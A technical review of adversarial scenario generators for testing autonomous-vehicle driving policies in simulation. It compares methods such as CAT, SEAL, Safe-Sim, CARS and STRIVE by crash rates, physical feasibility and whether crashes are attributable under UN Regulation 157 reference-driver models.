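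Hao and colleagues also trained an adversary without the naturalness term, and it learned to drive in ways no human would. Its acceleration peaked at 10.58 m/s², enough to go from 0 to 60 miles per hour in 2.5 seconds, whereas cars in ordinary simulated traffic peaked at 2.08 m/s². Some of its collisions were rear to rear. With the naturalness term, peak acceleration fell to 6.25 m/s², still three times that of ordinary traffic, and the unusual collision types disappeared. The adversary also hit the ego in fewer drives, 42% instead of 63%.

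Hao and colleagues combine naturalness and aggression into one weighted score and report a gain of 44% on a motorway and 1% at an intersection. The intersection gain depends on the weights. With equal weights, the adversary without the naturalness term scores higher on the published rewards, 0.73 to 0.65.

Another weakness is that the adversary's ten input numbers describe only itself and the ego vehicle, even though it loses a point for hitting a bystander. It hit other vehicles in about 6% of drives.

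### Motion built from learned manoeuvres

A designer can limit the adversary to manoeuvres that a model has learned from examples, instead of rewarding natural driving. *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro et al., 2024) calls these manoeuvres skills. Each is a one-second sequence of actions that a neural network compresses into a short code. A second network, trained on the moments before collisions, proposes codes that suit the current situation. The policy picks a skill, carries it out while observing the scene, and then picks another.

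Stoler and colleagues describe the skills as human-like, but the examples came from recorded traffic scenes in which the simulator's rule-based IDM drove every vehicle in place of the recorded drivers. An "adversarial" skill is therefore something an IDM car did shortly before an accident.

SEAL also needs an initial plan, which it picks from the 32 paths that CAT's forecasting network proposes. Where CAT picks the likeliest collision, SEAL trains a network to predict two scores for each path and adds them together:

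$$f_{\text{coll}} = e^{-\frac{1}{8}\min_t \lVert x^{\text{ego}}_t - x^{\text{adv}}_t\rVert}, \qquad f_{\text{diff}} = 1 - e^{-\frac{1}{8}\sum_t \lVert x^{\text{ego}}_t - \tilde{x}^{\text{ego}}_t\rVert}$$

$x$ is a vehicle's position in the new drive, and $\tilde{x}$ is the ego's position in the previous drive. The first score rewards closeness. The second rewards any change in the ego's driving, so an attack that forces a hard stop counts even without a crash.

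That second score saturates quickly. If the sum covers all 80 positions of an eight-second path, an ego that is on average half a metre from its previous position scores 0.99. The score therefore separates disturbed egos from undisturbed ones but barely distinguishes a small correction from an emergency stop.

SEAL's adversary follows the chosen path exactly at first. At a fixed time before the expected moment of greatest danger, the skill policy takes over and the adversary begins to react. Stoler and colleagues found that egos learned less from the adversary when it reacted from the start.

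Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Sim*, let every surrounding vehicle react, using a diffusion model. Training such a model starts with a recorded sequence of actions $\tau_0$ and adds random noise to it in K small steps:

$$q(\tau_k \mid \tau_{k-1}) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(\tau_k;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_k}\,\tau_{k-1},\ \beta_k \mathbf{I}\right)$$

where $\beta_k$ sets the amount of noise at step k. A neural network learns to undo these steps. Given pure noise, a map and the recent motion of nearby cars, it can then produce a new sequence that resembles recorded driving.

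Safe-Sim uses guidance to turn one vehicle into an attacker. At each denoising step, the gradient of a collision objective nudges the attacker's planned actions towards the ego, while other terms keep them close to normal driving. The simulator carries out only the first few actions before the model plans again from the new scene, so the attacker can respond when the ego brakes. Engineers can also choose the kind of collision by giving the model a rough path of the right shape, which it partly noises and then denoises.

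Safe-Sim adds the attack only at test time, so its diffusion model needs no retraining for each ego. But every new plan requires a full series of denoising steps, and Stoler and colleagues consider diffusion methods too slow for training an ego in the loop. Safe-Sim's equations of motion are also less restrictive than the bicycle model because they set a car's turning rate directly. They would let a stationary car rotate, and only the learned model discourages this.

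### Choosing the attacker at every step

All these methods choose the attacking vehicle at the start. If the ego changes lane or slows down, that vehicle may end up too far away to matter while another car moves into a threatening position. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator, CARS, that re-evaluates the choice throughout the drive.

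At every step, CARS describes each nearby vehicle i by 13 numbers $\phi_{i,t}$. They include its distance from the ego, its relative speed and heading, the bumper-to-bumper gap, the time until the gap would close, and how the distance has changed over the last five steps. A classifier made of many small decision trees converts these into a probability that the vehicle is the main threat, and CARS finds the highest:

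$$\hat{i}_t = \arg\max_i\, P_{\text{adv}}(i \mid \phi_{i,t})$$

CARS switches attackers only after the same new vehicle has ranked first for five steps in a row, or half a second. Without this delay, a momentary change in the geometry could make CARS replace the attacker before its approach had any effect. The drawback is that two cars closing at 10 m/s come five metres nearer during the delay.

Xiao and colleagues tested the classifier on 135 pairs of an ego vehicle and a labelled adversary. It ranked the labelled vehicle first in 83.0% of cases and among the top three in 97.8%. They consider the top-three figure more relevant because several vehicles can be plausible threats at once. However, CARS acts only on the top choice.

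CARS switched away from its first choice of attacker in 12 to 16% of drives. Xiao and colleagues publish no comparison with a version that never switches, so it is unclear how many crashes the switching added.

A diffusion model then drives the chosen vehicle, planning 20 steps, or two seconds, at a time. For each step h of the plan, the network predicts a mixture of eight bell curves over the clean action:

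$$p_\theta(\tau^0 \mid \tau^r, c, r) = \prod_{h=1}^{20}\ \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_{h,k}\,\mathcal{N}(\tau^0_h;\ \mu_{h,k}, \Sigma_{h,k})$$

Here $\tau^r$ is the plan with noise level r, c is the traffic context, and $w_{h,k}$ is the weight of curve k. A single curve would have to cover both braking and accelerating with one average, which might be an action nobody takes. With one curve, 27.4% of the attacker's time steps broke at least one physical limit, compared with 0.04% for the full model. The limits were 7 m/s² for acceleration, 12.65 m/s³ for jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration.

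At first, the model only imitates recorded drivers. Xiao and colleagues then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning, treating each denoising step as a decision. The reward R arrives only for the finished plan, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{r=1}^{R_0} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau^{r-1} \mid \tau^r, c)\; R(\tau^0, c)\right]$$

with $R_0$ the number of denoising steps. Only the model's own probabilities have to be differentiable, so training needs no gradients from the simulator or the ego. The updates use PPO, as in Hao and colleagues' method.

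The attacker is rewarded for closing the gap along the ego's direction of travel and for reducing its sideways offset. It also receives a bonus for a collision and a small penalty for time. The penalty for moving away is at most half the largest reward for approaching, so that the attacker can retreat a little without losing much reward.

Xiao and colleagues describe the generator as optimised for attributable crashes, but no term in its reward refers to a reference driver. They use one only afterwards, to sort the crashes. The reward does favour a steady approach over a sudden lunge, which may give the ego enough time to react. It also has no term for natural driving, so it does not keep the model close to the human driving it first learned. Even so, the attacker's peak acceleration averaged only 2.26 m/s².

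### Acting and precomputed attacks on the same ego

Stoler and colleagues compared their adversary SEAL, which reacts near the end of a scene, with CAT in the same scenes. CAT caused a crash in 82% of scenes with a replayed ego, but in only 46% with a learned ego that had never trained against attacks. SEAL's rate fell less, from 68% to 50%. The four-point gap against the learned ego is about as large as the variation between training runs, so SEAL did not cause clearly more crashes than CAT.

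Collisions were slower with SEAL, averaging 2.95 m/s across all the egos tested, compared with 4.14 m/s for CAT. SEAL also chooses its initial path differently from CAT, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reacting during the drive.

In 2026, Xiao and colleagues attacked one diffusion-based planner with several methods, including their own rule-based interception method inspired by CAT. They report attributable crashes both as a count and as a percentage of all crashes, so dividing the count by the percentage gives the total.

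| Method | How the attacker moves | Crashes | Time steps beyond physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | Precomputed path | about 411 | 36.39% |
| CAT-inspired interception | Rule-based curve | about 573 | 73.08% |
| Safe-Sim | Replans during the drive | 29 | 12.94% |
| CARS, one bell curve | Replans during the drive | 62 | 27.40% |
| CARS | Replans and can change attacker | 408 | 0.04% |

The number of drives per method is not published, so these totals are not success rates. They show that responding during the drive does not guarantee many crashes. The two methods that found many fewer crashes while replanning during the drive also broke the physical limits less often than the interception method. STRIVE found about as many crashes as CARS, with far rougher motion. The interception method lacks CAT's learned forecaster, so its result is weak evidence about CAT itself.

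CARS also had an advantage here because its reinforcement learning used this same planner as the ego, while Safe-Sim's diffusion model learns from recorded traffic and interacts with the ego only at test time.

Scores from different set-ups are even harder to compare. In *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), a learned generator controls all the traffic around the ego. The paper warns against comparing an ego's score in that traffic with its ordinary benchmark score, because the first measures the strength of the attack and the second measures the quality of the planner. It therefore calculates each drop in performance against an unattacked run of the same scenes.

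### Attacking an ego not seen in training

An adversary trained against one ego can learn to exploit that ego's particular behavior. Hao and colleagues tested their adversary only on the IDM and MOBIL drivers it had trained against. The original GOOSE experiments used a single IDM ego with fixed settings. Neither study shows how its adversary would affect a different driver.

The comparison by Stoler and colleagues includes such a test, since SEAL and their version of GOOSE were trained on drives with an IDM ego and then attacked learned ones. SEAL's 50% against the learned ego suggests that much of its skill carried over, though it was helped by a scoring network that takes the new ego's last five drives as input. GOOSE caused crashes in 37% of scenes, while the same ego crashed in 21% with no adversary. But this version of GOOSE had only five edits per scene, whereas the original was allowed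 up to 200 in training.

*AdvDiffuser* (2024) tries to make transfer easier. It generates traffic with a diffusion model and uses a small reward model, trained by reinforcement learning, to steer the samples towards dangerous scenarios, so the diffusion model can stay the same when the ego changes.

Xiao and colleagues ran the most direct test by keeping the trained CARS adversary fixed and changing the planner that drove the ego. The attributable share of crashes fell only slightly, from 88.7% with the original planner to 87.8% with a one-curve diffusion planner and 86.0% with CTG, a diffusion model from another research group. They conclude that the adversary does not depend on the planner used in training.

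The crash counts are less encouraging. The same division as before gives 408 crashes with the original planner, about 180 with the one-curve version and about 315 with CTG. If the researchers ran the same number of drives with each planner, the crash rate fell by more than half with the one-curve version and by nearly a quarter with CTG. The attributable share doesn't reflect this fall because it counts only drives that ended in a crash. Some of the fall may also be due to better driving by the replacement planners, and attacking each of them with another method could have shown this.

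The adversary also drove smoothly on unfamiliar roads. It broke the physical limits in none of its time steps on Chinese motorways and in 2.32% of them at a German roundabout. But all three planners in the swap are diffusion models, and Xiao and colleagues did not test the adversary against a rule-based ego such as IDM or a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

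## Crash rates against replayed, rule-based and learned vehicles

Three papers report crash rates for replayed, rule-based and learned egos against CAT, which picks the forecast path most likely to hit the ego. The rates for the replayed ego are close, at 90 to 95% of scenes, but those for the learned ego range from 30% to 69%.

### Three tests of one attack

All three experiments ran scenes from the Waymo dataset in MetaDrive, and all three used IDM as the rule-based ego. Zhang and colleagues tested CAT on 100 scenes. To aim an attack, CAT needs to know where the ego will be, and it takes this from recordings of the ego's latest drives through the same scene. It scores each of 32 candidate paths for the adversary as

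$$\text{score}_i = P_i \sum_{j=1}^{N} Q_j\,\alpha^{k_{ij}}$$

Here $P_i$ is the forecaster's probability for path i, and $Q_j$ is the probability that the ego's policy would drive as it did in recording j. $k_{ij}$ is the first time step at which the two paths collide, and the term is zero if they never collide. Because α is 0.99, later collisions count slightly less. N is the number of recordings, and Zhang and colleagues report results for N = 1 and N = 5.

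Nie and colleagues used 370 scenes and put every attack through the same two-stage test:

1. The ego drives through the unmodified scene, and the simulator records its path for nine seconds.
2. The simulator resets the scene, the attack method plans a path for the adversary against that recording, and the ego's software drives again with the adversary in place.

Only a replayed ego is certain to repeat its recorded path in the second stage.

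The third set of results comes from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026). It presents ADV-0, an adversary trained to lower the ego's total reward rather than only to cause collisions. The experiments draw on 500 Waymo scenes. The comparison of attacks seems to have used nearly all of these scenes, since many of the published crash rates are exact fractions of 494.

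The table shows CAT's attack success rate in each experiment.

| Experiment | Replayed ego | IDM ego | Learned ego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, one recorded drive | 91% | 71% | 62% |
| Zhang and colleagues, five recorded drives | 91% | 86% | 69% |
| Nie and colleagues, one recorded drive | 94.85% | 43.48% | 30.33% |
| ADV-0 experiments | 90.08% | 43.13% | 36.84% |

The last two rows agree well on the reactive egos, but they are not independent. Both papers list Wei Ma and Jian Sun as corresponding authors, and the two teams probably shared code.

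### Why the reactive scores differ

Part of the gap comes from how many recorded drives of the ego CAT had. Going from one drive to five raised its success by 15 percentage points against IDM and by 7 against the learned ego, but did nothing against the replayed ego, whose drives are all the same. IDM follows fixed rules, so five drives through the same unmodified scene should be nearly identical and add nothing. Because the extra drives did help, the recordings must have differed, probably because the ego was already responding to earlier attacks. During training, CAT adds each drive against an attack to the recordings it uses to generate the next one.

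But Nie and colleagues also gave CAT one recorded drive, and their figures against the same kinds of ego are still about 30 points below those of Zhang and colleagues. The choice of scenes does not easily explain the gap. Nie and colleagues started from the same 500 scenes but dropped those in which the adversary's original path was too short for a meaningful interaction or already broke the map's boundaries, and removing them should make attacks easier. Chance is not enough to explain the gap either. If the true rate were the 36.84% of the ADV-0 experiments, a random sample of 100 scenes would rarely give a figure more than ten points away, and Zhang and colleagues measured 62%.

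The egos themselves differed more than their shared labels suggest. Zhang and colleagues describe their learned ego only as a policy pre-trained on the Waymo data. In the same paper they trained another one from scratch on recorded traffic, with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called TD3, and attacked it on 100 held-out scenes. It crashed in 43%, against 62% for the pre-trained ego. Both of the other papers also trained a TD3 ego on recorded traffic and attacked it with CAT. When the egos are matched in this way, the three papers agree closely:

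| Experiment | Crashes in unmodified scenes | Crashes under CAT's attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 19.9% | 43.3% | 23.4 points |
| Nie and colleagues | 23% | 45.4% | 22 points |
| ADV-0 experiments | 21.0% | 45.5% | 24.5 points |

CAT's effect on a learned ego is reproducible, at least for one training recipe and one family of scenes. The 62% and 69% figures come from one particular policy, which crashed less often than the TD3 egos in ordinary scenes and far more often under attack.

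Nie and colleagues report a crash rate of 30.33% for their learned ego, lower than the 45.4% in the table above, although both egos learned from recorded traffic with TD3. The lower rate covers all 370 scenes, while the higher one covers only the 70 they held out from training. If the ego in the main comparison trained on some of the 370 scenes, its familiarity with them would explain much of the difference.

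The learned ego in the ADV-0 comparison trained with PPO, and its designers also changed its reward and sensors. It loses 10 points for a collision, compared with 1 for the egos of Zhang and colleagues, and earns a small bonus for speed. It has 30 laser beams instead of 72. If the beams are spread evenly around the car, the gap between neighbouring beams at 20 metres is 4.2 metres, about the length of a car, compared with 1.7 metres for 72 beams. The higher collision penalty should make the ego more careful, while the coarser sensing should make it slower to notice an attacker. The published results do not separate the two effects.

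Nie and colleagues gave their IDM ego rules for changing lanes and overtaking, but Zhang and colleagues publish no settings for theirs, so the difference between the two egos is harder to resolve.

### Crashes that happen with no adversary

In the ADV-0 experiments, the IDM ego crashed in 19.03% of unmodified scenes and the learned ego in 16.80%. Some of these crashes happen because replayed vehicles do not react to the ego. Suppose a recorded driver travelled at 12 m/s with another car 10 metres behind at the same speed. If the simulated ego settles at 10 m/s instead, the car behind gains 2 metres every second and hits it after five seconds. A real driver would have eased off the accelerator. Similarly, an ego that reaches a junction two seconds later than the recorded car may hit cross traffic that the recorded car missed.

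None of the three papers separates these crashes from those that the ego caused by driving badly, so a fair measure of the attack subtracts both kinds. If b is the crash rate without an adversary and c the rate under attack, the adversary's net effect is c − b. Provided that the attack prevents none of the crashes that would have happened anyway, the share of safe scenes that it turned into crashes is

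$$\frac{c-b}{1-b}$$

By the formula, CAT with one recorded drive turned 56% of the safe scenes into crashes against both IDM and the learned ego of Zhang and colleagues. They report a higher crash rate under attack for IDM (71%) than for the learned ego (62%), but IDM also crashed more often without an attack (34% of scenes, compared with 14%). In the ADV-0 experiments, the share of safe scenes turned into crashes is 30% for IDM and 24% for the learned ego.

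The next table gives the full comparison from the ADV-0 experiments. The "Change" columns show the difference in percentage points from the same ego with no adversary.

| Adversary | Replayed ego | IDM ego | Change | Learned ego | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.03% | – | 16.80% | – |
| Hand-written rule | 100.00% | 74.70% | +55.7 | 69.64% | +52.8 |
| ADV-0 | 91.10% | 45.83% | +26.8 | 40.68% | +23.9 |
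| CAT | 90.08% | 43.13% | +24.1 | 36.84% | +20.0 |
| SAGE | 74.53% | 36.50% | +17.5 | 35.40% | +18.6 |
| AdvTrajOpt | 69.64% | 26.92% | +7.9 | 28.95% | +12.2 |
| SEAL | 59.06% | 36.70% | +17.7 | 37.63% | +20.8 |
| KING | 23.28% | 24.49% | +5.5 | 21.26% | +4.5 |
| GOOSE | 20.46% | 24.48% | +5.5 | 13.88% | −2.9 |

AdvTrajOpt is a gradient search that shifts the adversary's recorded path, and ADV-0's figures are averages over six trained versions of its generator.

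KING and GOOSE hit the IDM ego slightly more often than the replayed ego, even though IDM can brake. This is because the score includes crashes that also happen in the unmodified scenes. Most of the IDM ego's crashes under these two attacks would probably have happened without them.

The learned ego crashed 2.9 points less often with GOOSE than with no adversary. An attack can prevent a crash when it replaces the recorded path of a vehicle that would otherwise have hit the ego. The drop is only about 14 scenes, though, so it is safest to conclude that GOOSE had no measurable effect on this ego. GOOSE was also the weakest of the six existing attacks that Nie and colleagues tried against their learned ego, with a success rate of 12.46%.

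Subtracting the crash rate without the adversary from the rate with it gives only the net change, so an attack that caused twenty new crashes and prevented twenty others would appear to have no effect. Listing each scene's outcome with and without the adversary would show both effects without extra simulation.

### The ranking of methods changes with the ego

In the ADV-0 experiments, SEAL's crash rate is 31 points below CAT's against the replayed ego, but 0.8 points above it, or about four scenes, against the learned ego. Nie and colleagues found the same pattern, with SEAL 31 points behind against the replayed ego and one point ahead against the learned one. Neither lead is large enough to show that SEAL is the stronger attack, but in both experiments the 31-point gap disappears against the learned ego. SEAL's late reactions, which don't help against a replayed ego, may explain part of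 this change, though SEAL also chooses its initial path differently.

AdvTrajOpt's crash rate is about 11 points higher than SEAL's against the replayed ego but 9 points lower against the learned one. Its gradient search fits the adversary's path closely to the ego's recorded path, which is probably why a small change in the ego's speed prevents the crash.

The replay ranking is still useful. In the ADV-0 experiments, the two strongest attacks and the two weakest are the same for the replayed and the learned ego, and SEAL is the only method that moves by more than one place. But replay badly distorts the gaps between methods. CAT is nearly four times as successful as KING against the replayed ego, but less than twice as successful against the learned ego. After subtracting the crashes that occur without an adversary, CAT's effect on the learned ego is still four to five times as large as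 KING's.

The methods are even harder to rank against a stronger ego. Nie and colleagues also tested a rule-based expert, which receives the true positions of all vehicles, forecasts its own path and theirs, and slows down when the forecasts overlap. CAT's success rate fell from 94.85% against the replayed ego, where it ranked second, to 18.21% against the expert, where it ranked fifth. SAGE at full aggression reached 19.84% against the expert, SEAL 19.45%, AdvTrajOpt 19.00% and KING 16.43%. With 370 scenes, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

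The crudest method, which Nie and colleagues took from Zhang and colleagues, has the highest crash rate against every ego in both papers. It selects points on the ego's future route, mixes them with points on the adversary's original path and fits a smooth curve through them. It hit the replayed ego in every scene. It remains effective against reactive egos, probably because the adversary occupies a stretch of the ego's route, whereas a path that crosses the route is dangerous only for a moment. But the adversary's motion was often physically impossible. Against the learned ego, the method's penalty for unrealistic acceleration and turning was 113.7, compared with 3.0 for CAT. A method may therefore have a high attack success rate because it is free to break physical limits.

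The test protocol also favours some methods. The published version of KING reruns the ego after every update of the attack, whereas the two-stage test gives every method a single recording made before the attack began. KING's 19.14% against the learned ego of Nie and colleagues is therefore a poor guide to how it performs when it can query the ego repeatedly.

Zhang and colleagues compared CAT with STRIVE, which runs the ego's planner at every step of its search. Against the replayed ego, CAT had a crash rate of 91% and STRIVE 85%. With one recorded drive of the ego, CAT trailed STRIVE by 11 points on IDM and by 4 on the learned ego. With five drives it led by three or four points, which is within the noise for 100 scenes. CAT needed 0.66 seconds per scene with one drive and 3.34 seconds with five, while STRIVE took 153 seconds. A few recordings of how the ego responds seem to provide most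 of the information about it that a long search does.

### Failures without a crash

An ego can fail without crashing, for example by stopping at a junction and never setting off again. The attack success rate counts such a drive as a failed attack. ADV-0 tries to find these cases by measuring harm by the ego's own reward. The ego gets about one point per metre of progress and 10 for reaching its destination, and loses 10 for crashing or leaving the road. If an attack makes it stop 30 metres short of its destination, its reward is about 40 points lower.

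Simulating every candidate attack would take too long during training, so ADV-0 estimates the reward by laying the adversary's path over recordings of the ego's recent drives. Each recording fixes the ego's progress and any departure from the road, so candidates can differ in this estimate only in whether and when they hit the recorded ego. The estimate favours early interceptions because these cut off the most progress. A reactive ego may avoid the collision, but often only by stopping or swerving.

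*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* checked the estimate by simulating every candidate against a reactive learned ego. The test used 20 held-out scenes with 32 candidates each, repeated at four stages of training and with five random seeds, for a total of 12,800 drives. The table compares four ways of choosing one attack from the 32.

| How the attack was chosen | Crashes | Failures without a crash | Ego's mean reward |
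|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 31% | 7% | 43.2 |
| For collisions only | 57% | 8% | 34.6 |
| By estimated reward | 51% | 21% | 29.9 |
| By true reward, after simulating all 32 | 54% | 23% | 27.6 |

The collision-only attack had the highest crash rate of the four, but it made the ego fail, with or without a crash, in 65% of drives, compared with 72% for the attack chosen by estimated reward. Even the best possible choice by reward caused slightly fewer crashes than the collision-only attack. The test covered only 20 scenes, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other roads, although the gap in failures without a crash is large.

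Some of these may not be real failures. In one published example, the adversary blocks an ego that is driving straight. The ego leaves the centre of its lane to avoid a crash and then stops making progress. A careful human driver might do the same and continue once the road was clear, but the scene ends after nine seconds and the reward measures only the lost distance. Telling a sensible wait from a real stall would require a longer simulation in which the adversary eventually moves away.

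A low crash rate can also make a driving policy look safer than it is. The rule-based expert of Nie and colleagues slows down for predicted danger, so its low crash rate may partly reflect drives that it never finished. Their table for it doesn't report route completion.

### What a replay score measures

The 12,800 simulated drives also test how well replay identifies the most damaging attacks. When the 32 candidates were ranked against a passive, replayed ego, the top-ranked attack was the most damaging one for the reactive ego in only 35% of cases and among the top four in 62%. Ranking the candidates against recordings of the ego's recent drives raised these figures to 61% and 84%. Picking at random would give 3% and 12.5%, so replay does help identify dangerous attacks, but ranking against a passive ego usually misses the worst one.

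A replay score measures whether a method can find a path, within its own limits on motion, that meets a known path at the right moment. The score depends only on the attack, because the replayed ego is the same recording in every laboratory, so it is a good check on whether two teams are running the same method. CAT's scores were similar in the three papers, at 91%, 94.85% and 90.08%. KING, however, scored 40.85% in the experiments of Nie and colleagues and 23.28% in the ADV-0 experiments. If the larger set of scenes used for ADV-0 contains the smaller one, the added scenes cannot explain the gap, because KING would still have scored about 31% had it failed in all of them. The two versions of the attack must then have differed in code or settings.

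Replay scores cannot be used to detect a stall or to measure how well an adversary adapts. They are also not an upper limit on a reactive ego's crash rate, because an ego that drives worse than the recorded human can crash where the replayed one is safe. The IDM ego did so in 19% of the unmodified scenes.

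## Which discovered crashes show a fault in the driving system

An adversary can make a reactive ego crash without exposing a fault in its driving system. The attack may require acceleration that no car can produce, or the adversary may cut in so late that nobody could have stopped. An engineer therefore has to check whether a real car could have moved as the adversary did (feasibility), whether a person might have driven that way (plausibility), and whether a competent driver in the ego's place would have avoided the crash (avoidability).

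### Motion that a real car could produce

Xiao and colleagues check feasibility by counting the time steps that break their physical limits. The count depends partly on how they process the data. The simulator stores positions ten times a second but does not record jerk, so they compute it by differencing the positions three times, dividing by 0.1 seconds each time. This multiplies any position error by about a thousand. They estimate the resulting noise at around 20 m/s³ even for smooth motion, well above their limit of 12.65 m/s³, so they smooth the positions first.

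The limits also vary in strictness. A car taking a bend with a 30-metre radius at 10 m/s has a sideways acceleration of 3.3 m/s², which is ordinary driving but exceeds the limit of 3 m/s². On roundabouts, Xiao and colleagues subtract the part of this acceleration that comes from following the curve. The realism penalty Nie and colleagues use for SAGE starts only at 6 m/s². A step that exceeds the stricter limit may therefore be brisk but possible driving.

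In the published figures for the interception method inspired by CAT, the adversary's peak acceleration averaged 28.9 m/s², nearly three times gravity, and its peak turning rate exceeded one and a half full turns a second, which no car can do. STRIVE's peak acceleration averaged 6.1 m/s², which is within a car's limits, but its peak jerk averaged 41.5 m/s³. STRIVE produces only two positions a second, and filling in the positions between them may have added some of that jerk.

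### Motion that a person might choose

A path can be physically possible and still be one that nobody would drive. To test for this, Rempe and colleagues compared each adversary's path with the most similar one in their recorded drives. STRIVE's adversaries were 0.72 metres from the nearest recorded path on average, compared with 0.97 metres for the bicycle-model method. This kind of measure makes any path that ends in a crash look unusual, because recorded drives contain no crashes.

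A crash can show a fault in the ego even when the attack that caused it is implausible. Suppose a car 40 metres ahead drifts slowly into the ego's lane, and the ego has three seconds to brake but never does. The ego has a fault whether a drunk driver or an optimiser caused the drift. Plausibility matters more for deciding how urgently to fix the fault, because that depends on how often such a drift happens on real roads.

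Whether a human would ever make an attack also matters to regulators. Under new United Nations rules, authorities will audit whether a manufacturer's test scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer could reasonably leave out an attack that no human would ever make. CARS, the generator of Xiao and colleagues, doesn't filter out such attacks, because it checks only feasibility and avoidability.

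### STRIVE's search for an escape

Rempe and colleagues give the example of an ego that several cars squeeze at once, where the crash is unavoidable and teaches the engineer nothing. STRIVE removes such scenes with a second optimisation, which starts from the finished attack and reverses the goal:

1. The search adjusts the other vehicles' latent vectors so that they keep to their paths from the attack.
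2. It adjusts the ego's latent vector to avoid every collision while staying probable under the traffic prior.
3. If it finds no collision-free path for the ego, STRIVE discards the scene.

The search found an escape in 82.4% of the crashes with a replayed ego and 86.8% of those with a rule-based planner. In scenes where both STRIVE and the bicycle-model method caused a crash with the replayed ego, the search found an escape for 83.5% of STRIVE's attacks and 73.4% of the bicycle-model method's. Crashes in which the adversary hit the ego from behind were the most likely to have no escape. Rempe and colleagues explain that the ego can do little about a careless driver behind it.

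An escape path proves that the crash was avoidable in principle. But the search optimises the ego's whole path with the adversary's future motion already given, so the ego can start to brake or steer before the adversary has done anything suspicious, which no driver could do. A failed search is also weak evidence that no escape exists, since gradient descent can miss one. An engineer therefore can't learn much from the solution rate about what a competent driver would have done, and needs a model of the driver for that.

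### The same attack with a different driver

Xiao and colleagues run each crash again with a reference driver in the ego's place. The adversary follows exactly the path that caused the original crash. The crash is attributable to the ego's driving system if the reference driver avoids it:

$$\mathbb{I}_{\text{attr}}(\mathcal{T}) = \mathbb{1}\left[\,C(\xi_{\text{ego}}(\mathcal{T})) = 1 \;\wedge\; C(\xi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{T})) = 0\,\right]$$

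Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the adversary's path, $\xi_{\text{ego}}$ is the original drive and $\xi_{\text{ref}}$ is the drive with the reference. C is 1 if the drive contains a collision and 0 otherwise.

The reference driver cannot steer. It follows the path that the ego drove and can only brake along it. If $a_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's braking at each step, its speed is

$$v(t) = \max\left(0,\; v_{\text{ego}}(t) - \Delta v(t)\right), \qquad \Delta v(t) = \Delta v(t-1) + a_{\text{ref}}(t)\,\Delta t$$

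with $v_{\text{ego}}$ the ego's original speed. Until the reference brakes, it reproduces the original drive exactly.

### The competent and careful driver

The standard for the reference comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. Wagner, a traffic researcher at the German Aerospace Centre, places these systems at roughly Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. Where the regulation sets no specific rule, the system must limit risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. The regulation also separates cut-ins that the system should handle from those that come too suddenly. In the text published by the legal database Lexploria, one condition for the first group is that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

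An annex to the regulation describes two computer models of such a driver. Xiao and colleagues use the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM) as their main reference. It compares the distance to the adversary, d, with a safe distance and an unsafe one:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = v_e\tau + \frac{v_e^2}{2b_c} - \frac{v_a^2}{2b_a} + d_0, \qquad d_{\text{unsafe}} = v_e\tau + \frac{v_e^2}{2b_m} - \frac{v_a^2}{2b_a}$$

The ego's speed is $v_e$ and the adversary's is $v_a$. The reaction time τ is 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking $b_c$ is 4 m/s², the hardest braking $b_m$ is 6 m/s², and $d_0$ is a margin of 2 metres. The model assumes that the adversary could brake at $b_a$ = 7 m/s². A score called PFS then measures how far the gap has shrunk from safe towards unsafe, with values limited to between 0 and 1:

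$$\text{PFS} = \frac{d_{\text{safe}} - (d - d_0)}{d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s cuts in 27 metres ahead of an ego travelling at 15 m/s. The safe distance is 34.2 metres and the unsafe distance is 22.9 metres, so PFS is 0.81, and the reference brakes at 0.81 × 4 = 3.2 m/s². When a collision is close at the current speeds, a second score, CFS, determines the braking instead. In this example, with the ego at constant speed, the reference would brake harder than 4 m/s² at gaps below 6.9 metres and at the full 6 m/s² below 5.8 metres. Braking always begins after the reaction time and builds up at 12.65 m/s³, so it takes another half-second to reach full braking.

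FSM's graded response distinguishes it from the two models Xiao and colleagues use as cross-checks. CC-JP, a Japanese model of the competent and careful driver, either does nothing or brakes fully. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model from 2017, defines a safety envelope (the distances a car must keep from others) and also treats braking as all or nothing. The three models differ mainly in how long the driver takes to react and how hard it can brake. The regulation's own models also rest on assumptions about people, and nobody had validated them against human behaviour in real near-crashes when they became part of the regulation.

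### How many crashes pass

The table shows results on nuScenes scenes, with the same diffusion planner driving the ego vehicle each time. The last column counts crashes that are attributable under FSM and in which the adversary stayed within the physical limits at every time step.

| Method | Attributable under FSM | Under CC-JP | Under RSS | Time steps beyond physical limits | Attributable crashes (FSM) | Of these, fully within limits |
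|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% | 362 | 352 |
| CARS, one bell curve | 45.2% | 35.5% | 53.2% | 27.40% | 28 | 7 |
| Safe-Sim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.94% | 13 | 0 |
| CAT-inspired interception | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.08% | 121 | 0 |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.39% | 30 | 3 |

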